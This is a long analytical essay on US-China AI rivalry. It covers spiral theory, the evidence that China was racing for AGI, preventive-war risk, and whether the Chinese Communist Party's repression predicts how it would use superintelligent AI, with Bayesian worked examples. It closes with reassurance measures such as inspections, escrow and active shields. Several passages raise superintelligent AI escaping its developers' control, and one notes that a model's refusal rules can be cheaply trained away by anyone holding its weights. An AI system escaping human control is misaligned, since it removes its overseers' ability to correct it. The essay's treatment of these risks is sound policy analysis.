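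The MIT handout proposes a few more tests for choosing between concession and firmness. An aggressor that knows it is one will assume that others know it too, and will take any concession as weakness. But some aggressors, such as the Kaiser's Germany, forget their aggressive acts as soon as they commit them, and firmness may just enrage them. Conceding a legitimate claim is safer than conceding an illegitimate one, because the rival is less likely to expect further concessions. Conceding to a strong state is riskier, because it will probably attribute the concession to its own threats. Above all, a government should ask whether what it gives up would help the rival take more. In 1938, that test should have drawn attention to Czechoslovakia's fortifications, because losing them would make further German expansion easier.

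In Kydd's model, a weak state, or one that arms races and war would hurt especially badly, is the most likely to hold back to show that it is peaceful. If so, a large buildup by such a state is a worse sign than the same buildup by a strong one, unless something has recently frightened it. None of these tests helps an observer who, like Weinberger, has not decided what behavior would count against their own reading of the rival. Deciding this is a precaution from Jervis's 1976 book, which Domsalla notes in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*.

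These tests work badly on the many states that are both ambitious and afraid. Glaser calls these states mixed and thinks Russia may be one. Russia wanted Ukraine before NATO moved toward including it, and the prospect of NATO expansion then made Russia feel less safe as well. Deterring a mixed state frightens it, but showing restraint tempts it to act on its ambitions. Glaser thinks the West probably never had a good way to prevent the 2022 invasion.

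### Whether China was in the race

Relations between the United States and China over AI resemble a spiral in several ways. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from spring 2026, American fears began with a 2017 plan by China's State Council to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

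In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said a few weeks earlier that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Over the next two years, some officials came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The Trump administration dropped much of this theory but still treated AI as a race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is competing for global dominance in AI.

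There is little evidence that Beijing was also racing to build superintelligence. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan, concerns the use of AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The country's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. A state program to build AGI by the methods of American companies would need to pool the country's computing power, and the government had made no concerted effort to do so. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

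Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A secret program would not appear in a published plan, so silence in the plans is only modest evidence against one. Pooled computing power would be harder to hide, so its absence is stronger evidence. But Chinese companies are short of advanced chips partly because of the American controls, so their smaller spending after 2022 may be a result of the controls rather than a sign that China never wanted to race. The clearest evidence comes from before the controls began in October 2022. Transformer reports no Chinese government push for AGI in that period, though it does report that the government wanted to lead in AI generally, as many governments do.

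Nor was Washington simply imagining things. American officials had military reasons for the chip controls that did not depend on AGI, and China had been spending heavily to replace foreign chips since 2014. A government could reasonably restrict chips that help a rival's army without believing that the rival was about to build superintelligence. It is the claim about the race for AGI that ran ahead of the evidence, and many people who repeated it stood to gain from it. Transformer names defense contractors seeking budgets, AI companies fighting regulation, and an investor whose fund bets on the boom. (It also discloses that its own main funder had backed two of the research groups that influenced the Biden administration's thinking.)

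### How the controls looked from Beijing

China responded to the controls with a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of all-round containment and suppression of China. That summer Beijing began requiring licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in 2024 it set up a new state fund of about $47 billion for its chip industry.

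Even a benign China that had just lost its supply of advanced chips would have wanted its own and looked for some way to hit back, though to an American observer this may look like preparation for a contest. If a benign China would have reacted this way 90 percent of the time and a hostile one always would, an observer's trust of 0.6 that China is benign should fall to 0.57. An observer whose trust falls much further is ignoring that China was responding to an American act.

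American writing about AI could also frighten a benign China. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a strategy in which allied democracies would advance AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries would then have to choose between becoming liberal democracies in return for AI's economic benefits and facing a militarily superior alliance. Amodei was not speaking for the government, but a Communist Party with no ambitions beyond its own borders would still have read this as a plan to remove it from power.

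Racing language may do harm inside China too. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the American action plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is little evidence of what China's leaders thought, but the mechanism is plausible because it works in Washington as well. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion of AI regulation with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Within days, however, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

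On this evidence, the AI race looks most like a mixture of Van Evera's kinds. Washington seems to have misread what Beijing was trying to do with AI, a mistake that better study could correct. It is less clear that better study would remove the rivalry over chips and weapons. Glaser points out that, in the dispute over Taiwan, even purely defensive American weapons threaten China, because they make the island harder to coerce and might encourage it to declare independence. Advanced AI that helped defend Taiwan would presumably threaten China in the same way.

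### Fear of an AI leader as a reason to attack

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may start a preventive war to stop it. Van Evera's *Military Power and the Causes of War* distinguishes this from preemptive war, in which a state strikes because it expects the other side to strike first, and gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as an example.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on how great the danger is. James Fearon doubts that AGI will ever let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, and keep its systems off any network. If he is right, even a country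 with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. If they think a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them, they may attack even if the rival could never have done so. Miles Brundage likewise warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first."

A state is more tempted to attack if it has options short of war. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that would lose 10 by going to war and 100 by being trampled should tolerate up to a 10 percent risk of being trampled. If it could remove the danger by sabotaging the rival's data centers, at a loss of 1, it would tolerate only a 1 percent risk. Mueller notes that a cyberattack, a sabotaged plant or an assassination might stay secret, in which case the victim could not credibly threaten to retaliate. In practice the loss from sabotage would be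 higher, because sabotage would often only delay the rival and might start the war it was meant to avoid.

Sarah Kreps and Brundage also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because each side can only guess how far the other has got, so a quicker and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. His worry seems stronger unless the race really is open, because a fast, secret race would keep the uncertainty and add accidents.

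The Lowy Institute describes a grimmer form of preemption, in which a country releases an AGI system it knows is unsafe so that the other country can't release one first. Each side would accept a real chance of catastrophe because it thought defeat was worse. The argument depends on the winner taking everything. If Fearon is right, the loser would still have its nuclear deterrent and would lose much less, so far fewer such gambles would make sense. The size of the advantage also limits Baliga and Sjöström's result about talk. If the advantage of moving first is large enough, even fairly peaceful governments will want to move first, and talking to them will not help.

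### Racing on capabilities alone

Many people who favor racing would say they don't need to know what China intends. Crowe made the same argument about Germany. In his conclusion he offered two theories of German policy, a deliberate plan for supremacy and a confused drift toward it, and said the British government did not have to choose between them. He reasoned that drift could become a deliberate plan at any time, and that a Germany that became supreme by drifting would be just as dangerous.

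The argument for assuming the worst is a serious one when applied to AI. A country with superintelligent AI and no rival could do enormous harm under new leaders, whatever its current leaders want. If a state can insure against a loss of 100 by spending 5 on arms, it should do so whenever the chance of hostility is above 5 percent, and few people in Washington or Beijing would put the chance that low. The advocates of the hydrogen bomb reasoned the same way, warning that if the Russians got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain."

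The calculation is weak because it treats the rival's conduct as fixed. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases in which only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did, and recommended building, but it left out the case in which neither did. Suppose, in the example, that arming also frightens a benign rival into a confrontation, with a 10 percent chance of a war that brings a loss of 100. The expected loss from arming is now 5 plus 10 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the rival is hostile, and arming is the better choice only if p is above about 14 percent. That nearly triples the threshold, though an observer who puts p at 40 percent should still arm.

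A rival's capabilities can justify a good deal of effort even without a view of its intentions, but how much depends on what the effort is for. A country can protect its nuclear forces from AI-assisted attack, harden its power grid, and keep its own companies near the frontier without leaving the other side helpless. Capabilities are a poor argument for seeking the largest possible lead, because by Crowe's reasoning such a lead would give Beijing grounds to stop the United States whatever Americans intended. Racing also raises the risk that the AI itself escapes control, because it leaves less time for safety work.

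## Whether China's repression predicts its conduct with superintelligent AI

Crowe thought Britain could set its policy toward Germany without deciding what Germany wanted, but most people who argue for an American lead in AI do judge what China wants. They point to how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) treats its own citizens and expect it to treat foreigners much the same way once superintelligent AI has made it strong enough.

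### The argument in its advocates' words

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the best-known versions of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects a lead of a year or two in superintelligent AI to be as decisive as the technological lead that let an American-led coalition defeat the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP," and then lists reasons to fear them. The party still honors Mao Zedong, whose rule killed tens of millions of people. It put a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang, in camps. It crushed Hong Kong's freedoms, made Xi Jinping leader for life, and built a system of mass surveillance and censorship. Aschenbrenner allows that the party might leave other countries alone even with superintelligent AI. But he adds that "the history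 of dictators of their ilk is not pretty" and concludes that the free world must win the race.

Some items on his list are not domestic repression, including the party's threats to take Taiwan by force, its pressure on families whose children join protests abroad, and its wish for a world order centered on China. These bear more directly on how the party deals with people outside its control, so a reader persuaded by the list should check which items they are relying on.

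Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a related argument. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) argues for an "entente strategy," in which a coalition of democracies leads in AI, both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering democracies and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian states. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) ranks the groups most likely to seize power with AI, based on their access to AI, their political power and their "existing history of repression." It puts the CCP first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies.

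Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a company policy paper, gives the fullest version of the argument. It moves from the surveillance of Xinjiang to China's sale of similar technology to other autocrats, and then to the Chinese military's plans for AI. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted a coalition that would admit any country that met its standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression, and contain the regimes that "remain committed to repression."

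Amodei has since called for slower AI development, but his view of China has not softened. In September 2026 he set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose last step is global coordination, including with authoritarian governments. He wrote there that Chinese AI projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies," in a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticizes in *The Race to What?* Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

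Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain if Washington kept chips from them. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. China's commerce ministry dismissed the September essay as a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). That response doesn't help show whether the argument is right, because Amodei had asked Washington to keep refusing China advanced chips and the machines for making them, and both a peaceful China and a hostile one would have objected.

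### Four claims that have to hold

People who say that America must win the AI race often have different dangers in mind, and Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* separates three. China might overthrow the American government, perhaps as part of taking over the world. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copied its system. Or the Communist Party might become so secure that nobody could ever remove it. Panickssery thinks most advocates mean the takeover, for which the evidence is thinnest.

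To get from the camps in Xinjiang to Chinese domination of the world, four claims have to be true:

1. The party represses people because it wants control for its own sake, and not only because it fears losing power.
2. It wants that control over foreigners as well as over people in China.
3. The wish would survive a great gain in power.
4. The Chinese state would direct the AI, instead of the AI itself or a faction in Beijing.

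If an observer gives each of the four claims a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. The overall risk of Chinese domination could be higher, because China might also dominate others for reasons unrelated to its repression, such as fear of an American attack.

The argument also assumes that a lead in AI would give China a decisive strategic advantage. Bauschard calls this an incomplete chain, because advocates rarely specify what China would lead in, by how much, or how a better model would strengthen its army. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar objection in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. Anthropic expects a regime to field new military capabilities within weeks, but Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armies.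 A reader replied that he was neglecting the chance that AI will improve very quickly by helping to build its successors. Amodei supports the reader's point in his September essay, where he reports that this has already made progress drastically faster. Armies would still need factories and trained units, so Ding's point has some force even if the models improve very quickly.

Even a certain advantage would only settle what China could do. The four claims are about what it would do.

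### Control or fear

The best evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party wants is how it acts where it faces the fewest limits. Inside China, no court, election or newspaper can stop it, so its treatment of its own citizens is the largest sample of how it treats people who can't resist.

The party also keeps repressing people when doing so is expensive. In 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang. Congress banned most imports from the region, and the European Parliament froze an investment agreement that Beijing had spent seven years negotiating. The repression continued, and a government that accepts such losses must care a great deal about what it gets in return.

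Repression could give the party either control or safety, however. The party has the most power at home, but it also has the most to lose there. An Australian journalist cannot bring down the government in Beijing, but Chinese protesters frightened it so badly in 1989 that it sent in the army. A party that only wanted to survive might also accept sanctions if it thought the alternative was losing power as the Soviet Communist Party did.

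Some of the party's controls cover behavior that poses little threat to its rule. For 35 years it limited most urban couples to one child, and in 2021 it limited children to three hours of online games a week. These rules suggest that the party feels entitled to shape people's lives well beyond what its survival requires. But governments that nobody regards as a threat also regulate children's lives. Australia, for example, has since barred children under 16 from social media. A government's willingness to manage its own citizens' lives is therefore weak evidence that it wants to conquer other countries.

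The repression in Xinjiang suggests that the party is afraid and also wants control for its own sake. The government faced real violence, including a knife attack at Kunming's railway station in 2014 that killed 31 people. But the camps also held people for praying regularly or having relatives abroad, and a government that only wanted to stop attacks would have had little reason to detain them.

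### Whether a secure party would relax

If fear drives much of the repression, superintelligent AI might make the party less harsh. Leaders who knew that no rebellion could succeed would have less reason to jail writers or block websites. This is the most hopeful reply to Aschenbrenner, and it has some plausibility.

China's recent history counts against the idea that its leaders would ease repression once they felt secure. Since Xi took power in 2012, the country has grown much richer and stronger, and the party has tightened its control. Its leaders may still have felt insecure, but then it is hard to say how much power would reassure them. The largest relaxations in communist states have followed the death of a leader, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin died in 1953 and in China after Mao died in 1976. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligent AI would let a dictator lock in power by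 removing the risk of coups and uprisings. A relaxation that depended on a change of leader might then never happen.

Hong Kong is the closest thing to a small test. In 1984 Beijing promised that the city would keep a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after Britain returned it in 1997. At the handover, Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of the mainland's, and Beijing needed the city's banks and good reputation. By 2020 its economy was less than 3 percent the size of the mainland's. That year Beijing imposed a national security law, and the authorities later jailed most of the city's leading opposition politicians. It looks very much as if Beijing kept its promise only as long as it was useful. But huge protests in 2019 had alarmed the party, so fear could also explain the timing.

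AI could also remove a limit the party still faces at home. Amodei and Anthropic both point out that rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that some refuse. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party replaced him and sent other units, but a leader can't always count on finding willing ones. Autonomous weapons would not refuse, and software that read every message would not get tired or ignore what it found. On this view the domestic record understates what the party would do, because it comes from a time when repression needed the cooperation of millions of officials, soldiers and informers.

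If the Chinese Communist Party were secure in power and had superintelligent AI, it might imprison fewer people and still leave everyone less free, because it could stop dissent before anyone acted on it. Fewer prisoners would then be poor evidence that the party wanted less control.

### Whether the wish for control reaches foreigners

The line between China's domestic and foreign conduct is blurry. The Qing dynasty conquered Xinjiang, whose name means "new frontier," in the 1750s, and Communist troops entered Tibet in 1950. Uyghurs and Tibetans are Chinese citizens because earlier Chinese governments took their land, much as Algerians lived under French rule because France had conquered them. China's domestic record therefore includes evidence of how Beijing governs distinct peoples who did not choose its rule, and it governs them more harshly than it governs anyone else.

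Repression in Xinjiang doesn't show that Beijing wants to govern Kenyans the same way. The repression is a case of issue ambiguity, because several aims could explain it. The party may want to prevent secession, to make everyone inside China's borders culturally alike, or to dominate people it considers inferior. Only the last clearly extends to foreigners. The party regards Xinjiang and Tibet as parts of China that it must hold, and it has made no such claim on most of the world. It even gave up territory to several of Xinjiang's neighbors in return for help against separatists.

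There is better evidence that the party wants to control what foreigners say about it. After the Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the jailed writer Liu Xiaobo, China froze relations with Norway for six years. In 2020 Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19, and China soon put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. China therefore punishes critics abroad as well as at home, but so far the penalties abroad have mostly been commercial, and the disputes have nearly always been about China itself.

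The main evidence against predicting China's conduct from its repression is that China has expanded little. Panickssery notes that it has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual defense treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 foreign bases. China spends 1.7 percent of its national income on its military, compared with 3.4 percent for the United States. It has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Panickssery cites the American diplomat Henry Kissinger's view that Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, while the Chinese do not seek converts.

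Some of this is too generous to China. Panickssery writes that China has never attacked a country that does not border it, though a Ming fleet fought a kingdom in Sri Lanka in the early fifteenth century. More important, China has fourteen land neighbors, and a state bent on conquest would normally start with its neighbors. Panickssery also knows of no Chinese attempt to overthrow a foreign government covertly. But in the 1960s and 1970s, Mao's China tried to export its system by arming communist rebels who sought to overthrow the governments of Burma and Thailand. It wound down this support after Mao died and his successors wanted trade. That change is encouraging about China today, but it also suggests that new leaders could reverse the policy again.

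Even the accurate parts of the record are weak evidence, because a patient hostile state would also have kept its army modest while it grew. Panickssery gives the counterexample of the United States in 1895. A European could have dismissed its industrial growth because the country had almost no army and rarely left its own continent. Within a few years it defeated Spain, took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, and started a brutal war against Filipinos who wanted independence.

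By 1895 the United States had already taken land from Mexico and from Native American nations. A European who had counted those conquests would not have thought it passive, and would have been less surprised when it expanded overseas in 1898. By the same reasoning, in judging China's intentions, its wars with its neighbors and its rule over Tibet and Xinjiang deserve more weight than its lack of distant bases.

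The American example also undermines the argument from repression, because the United States became an overseas empire while it was a democracy. If countries tend to become aggressive as they become strong, China's growing power is the main reason to worry, and its repression adds little to the forecast. Panickssery likewise writes that the counterargument has to rest on a general view of human nature and government. Someone who holds that view should be nearly as worried about an American lead.

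### Who would command the AI

Even a government determined to dominate the world would need the AI to obey it. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes says both that Chinese projects would run serious risks of losing control and that China could dominate democracies even if it avoided those risks. Repression is evidence about only the second danger. If superintelligent AI would escape whoever built it, the character of China's government matters much less.

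The physicist Max Tegmark takes this objection furthest. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls Amodei's strategy fundamentally flawed whatever one's geopolitical preferences, mainly because he expects that neither side could control the AI it built. On that view, an American victory in the race would be as bad as a Chinese one. The argument from repression matters more to observers who are more confident that developers can keep superintelligent AI under control.

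The party's record does help predict who inside China would control superintelligent AI. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. A party that reacts so quickly to a billionaire's complaint is unlikely to let a private company control superintelligent AI. It would probably also try hard to keep control of the AI itself, although officials afraid of their superiors may hide signs of trouble.

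However, the party might lose power to one person. Today even Xi depends on generals, police chiefs and provincial officials who could withdraw their support. Aschenbrenner describes robotic forces that a leader could command alone. If that leader no longer needed the party, its seventy-year record would be a poor guide, and the forecast would depend on that leader's aims. The leader might be Xi, an unknown successor, or the head of the security services at the time. Amodei worries that AI could similarly let a few people in democracies get around safeguards that depend on soldiers and officials refusing illegal orders.

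### How much repression should change an estimate

Bayes' rule can show where people disagree about this evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 30 percent chance that China would use a decisive strategic advantage to dominate other countries, and thinks a China of that kind would be 95 percent likely to repress its own citizens harshly. These numbers are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them. The observer must then estimate how likely harsh repression would be in a China that would not dominate others, and can do so only by looking at other states.

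Suppose there are 1,000 possible Chinas. In 300 of them the government would dominate others, and in 700 it would not. Of the 300, 285 repress their citizens. If the 700 repress as often as one-party states generally do, say 80 percent of the time, 560 of them are repressive. The government would then dominate others in 285 of the 845 repressive Chinas, or about 34 percent. If the 700 instead repress as often as a mixed group of states does, say 40 percent of the time, 280 of them are repressive, and the share rises to about 50 percent.

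| Comparison group | Share that represses harshly | Likelihood ratio | Chance of domination after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-party states | 80% | 1.2 | 34% |
| A mixture of all kinds of states | 40% | 2.4 | 50% |
| Established democracies | 5% | 19 | 89% |

Every row uses the same facts about China, so the result depends on the comparison group. An American who reads about the camps will naturally compare China with the United States, which is close to the comparison in the bottom row. But the observer is trying to distinguish a China that would dominate others from a China that would not, and both have the same ruling party.

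The right group depends on what the observer counted in the starting estimate. If the 30 percent was an estimate for a powerful one-party state, it already reflects China's kind of government. Repression is normal in such states, so the observer should use the 80 percent figure and hardly change the estimate. The 40 percent figure is right for an observer who started from great powers in general, whatever their form of government. An observer who starts with a high estimate because China is a dictatorship, and then raises it because China behaves like one, counts the same fact twice.

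An advocate can strengthen the argument by citing more specific behavior. Almost every one-party state censors newspapers and jails dissidents, but few have detained a large part of an ethnic minority. Suppose 40 percent of the one-party states that would dominate others would carry out such detentions, and 15 percent of those that would not. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.7, and the observer's estimate that China would dominate others rises from 30 to 53 percent. So the unusual parts of China's record should count for much more than the parts it shares with Vietnam and Cuba. The 15 percent figure is the weak point, because a frightened government facing separatists on its border might be much more likely than that to detain a minority. At 30 percent, the estimate would rise only to about 36 percent.

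The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. With the table's first two ratios, someone like Panickssery, who sees little sign of Chinese ambition, might start at 5 percent and end at 6 or 11 percent. Someone who thinks any great power would use unchecked dominance might start at 70 percent and end at 73 or 85 percent. The two could agree on every fact about Xinjiang and still recommend opposite policies. They would do better to argue about what strong states have done when nobody could stop them.

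### Use against China's own citizens

The safest prediction to draw from China's repression is that the party would use superintelligent AI to watch and control people in China. It already uses AI this way, so the prediction is only that it will continue with a better tool. Amodei says that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there, and that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from it. The first claim on the list matters little to this prediction, because a party that represses out of fear would want the tool as much as one that enjoys control.

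This prediction alone is a good reason not to sell the party surveillance technology. But an American lead would not by itself protect anyone in China. Amodei concedes that rival powers with equally good AI could each go on repressing their own populations. To prevent this, the democracies would have to use their lead to interfere in how China is governed, which would give the party more to fear from the West. Amodei does hope that a coalition could "limit their AI totalitarian abuses," and Panickssery thinks his remark about AI making repressive governments extremely difficult to overthrow points "with unusual directness" to a worry that China could protect its regime from the West.

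Anthropic adds that China's exports help other autocrats stifle dissent. They already have, though the buyers are governments that wanted the equipment. Ding calls it a "big leap" to conclude that repression would become entrenched around the world if China kept pace in AI. He compares this fear to the earlier hope that the internet would spread democracy. Technology did not decide how governments behaved then, and he doubts that it will now.

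### Coercion of neighbors

China's repression moderately supports the prediction that it would use superintelligent AI to coerce its neighbors. The support varies by neighbor and is strongest for Taiwan, because the party considers the island part of China and doesn't accept that Taiwanese people are foreigners. The party's treatment of Hong Kong, which it had also promised autonomy, is therefore a good guide to how it would govern Taiwan after taking it.

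China's conduct at sea and its use of trade penalties are better evidence of how it would treat the Philippines or Japan than its repression at home is. It has built bases on disputed reefs, and its coast guard has used water cannon on Philippine boats. An observer who knew nothing about Xinjiang would still expect a much stronger China to press its claims harder. Repression adds something to the forecast, mainly because no opposition party or free newspaper in China could object if the leadership went too far. The statistical link between harsh repression and ordinary military disputes is modest, but it also fits this prediction better than the other two predictions.

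### Domination of the world

Repression gives the least support to the prediction that China would try to take over the world. That prediction requires all four claims, and we can't check it against how other states behaved because no state has ever had the opportunity. One reader of Panickssery's essay wrote that China would obviously take over the world if it could do so easily, with little loss and near certainty of success. The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to conquer anyone. But it had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response, so conquest would have been difficult and would have brought heavy losses.

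An ideology that claimed a right to rule foreigners, as Nazism did, would be a much stronger warning than domestic repression. The Chinese Communist Party's official doctrine makes no such claim, and its talk of China's return to the center of world affairs could mean anything from more votes in international organizations to a system in which no country dares to refuse Beijing. Aschenbrenner takes this ambition as a sign of danger, but Kissinger's account suggests that China wants other countries to defer to it more than to adopt its system, which could still be unpleasant for them.

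A powerful China might also dominate other countries for a reason unrelated to how it treats its own people. Any country that led in superintelligent AI would have reason to stop all others from building their own, because a rival's system could end its lead or escape control. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world." If China led, it could want the same, and it would have to monitor laboratories and data centers everywhere to catch cheating. It could end up policing the world without having wanted to rule foreigners. China's repression is poor evidence of whether it would take on that role but fairly good evidence of how it would treat people who resisted.

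## What the United States and China could signal about advanced AI

The camps in Xinjiang are at best indirect evidence of what China would do with superintelligent AI. A government's actions on AI itself could be better evidence, if a government planning to dominate others would find them much harder to take.

### What a revealing act would look like

Suppose China offered to let foreign inspectors into every large data center on its territory. China might refuse to do this even if it had no wish to dominate anyone, to protect its commercial and military secrets, but it would have more to hide if it were planning to dominate others. Say there is a 20 percent chance that China would make the offer without such a plan, and a 2 percent chance that it would make the offer with one. An observer who starts with a 30 percent chance that China would dominate others should then lower the estimate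 to about 4 percent. Evidence of repression never changed the estimate that much when China was compared with other one-party states.

If the offer never came, the estimate should rise only to about 34 percent. Learning that a one-party state represses its citizens should raise it at least as much.

Inspections would make a decisive advantage harder to reach, which a sunk cost does not do, so accepting them would be a bigger sacrifice for a state that wants such an advantage than for one that doesn't.

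### Costly signals applied to AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was the first full treatment of costly signals about AI. It sorts AI policies by Quek's four kinds of cost. A government ties its hands when it publicly commits to testing AI models, and it sinks costs when it builds testing facilities or makes developers license their algorithms. It takes on installment costs when it accepts ongoing verification of its AI systems or accounts for the chips in its data centers. Making models easier to interpret is a reducible cost, because the developer pays at the start and can recover some of the expense later.

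Most of these are weak evidence about whether a state seeks dominance, since any government would pay for testing facilities to get AI that works. Accounting for chips is more promising, at least if foreigners can see the accounts, because it would make a secret project harder to run.

The report's case studies cover military AI, "democratic AI" (AI policy built around human rights and privacy), and companies' release of language models. The last study includes Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product, giving up an early lead in the market. The decision is evidence about the company and shows very little about the US government, but foreign governments may not separate the two. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the British-based, American-owned company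 DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

Signals can also do harm the sender did not intend. CSET warns that American talk of democratic AI may alienate partners who do not share democratic values and invite charges of hypocrisy. The Communist Party may also hear it as a threat. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends that governments rehearse such signals in exercises with rivals as well as allies, to learn how the other side understands them.

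### Measures the United States could take soon

Patell and Guest discuss measures Washington could take to convince rivals that it would not trample them. They doubt any single measure would be enough but think several together might be.

Regular diplomacy is the easiest option. If American officials stress the same goals for years, rivals get some evidence about what they want, and continued contact gives rivals a chance to notice if those goals change. Washington would also learn whether anyone believed it. But private assurances are easy to give even when they are false, and they reflect what American leaders want before gaining the advantage. A government might not learn that its assurances had failed to convince a rival until the rival attacked. Patell and Guest therefore value talks mainly as a place to negotiate stronger measures.

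Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States already promised this respect in the UN Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. An AI that followed such a rule would refuse to help its own government subjugate another country. But developers cannot yet make models follow their specifications reliably, and anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can cheaply train it not to refuse. A government intent on dominance could also publish the rule and secretly remove it from its military's version.

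Another option is to build limits into the chips, so that AI systems running on them cannot acquire certain dangerous abilities. The technology may take several years to develop. Even if it worked, an AI that could not design weapons might still make discoveries in physics or biology that people could turn into weapons. Blocking those discoveries too would mean giving up much useful science.

American institutions offer more possibilities. Presidents could appoint military leaders with a record of restraint, though foreigners may not know the record, and nobody has a record of restraint while holding a decisive advantage. The Pentagon could let more members of Congress oversee secret weapons programs that use AI, but new rules for AI-designed weapons may suggest that such weapons are coming, which could frighten the rival.

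Congress could also demand a say before any first strike. Under current law a president must end unauthorized hostilities within 60 days, but the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya in 2011 did not count as hostilities. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, so a useful law would need to define combat differently.

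China would find institutional checks harder to use as a signal. Its legislature approves nearly everything that party leaders put before it, so few foreigners would believe that it could stop Xi from launching an attack. Whether or not repression reveals hostile aims, it makes it harder for the party to reassure other countries, because it has removed courts, newspapers and opponents that could hold leaders to a promise.

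### Assets in escrow and weapons that cannot attack first

Patell and Guest also consider more drastic measures, which they admit are far outside what Washington would accept today.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold valuable American assets and keep or destroy them if the United States attacked. The assets would have to stay in escrow indefinitely, or an aggressive government could wait to attack until it got them back. Patell and Guest suggest computer chips, because the United States could place them in a country it did not control and still use them remotely.

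It is hard to say how many chips would be enough, because a country that AI had made much richer might barely notice losing them. Patell and Guest suggest historical artifacts as one alternative, since AI would not make those more plentiful. A dominant state might also take its assets back by force. The holder could threaten to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the aggressor would have to strike two targets at once.

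The strongest measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would make it very difficult or impossible for a state to dominate others even if it later wanted to. One example is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal and the rival was sure that nobody was building ordinary weapons in secret. The owner would also try to deceive the sensors by faking an enemy attack, and the enemy would try to hide a real one. A weapon that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace would be easier to agree on, because it only has to detect its own location.

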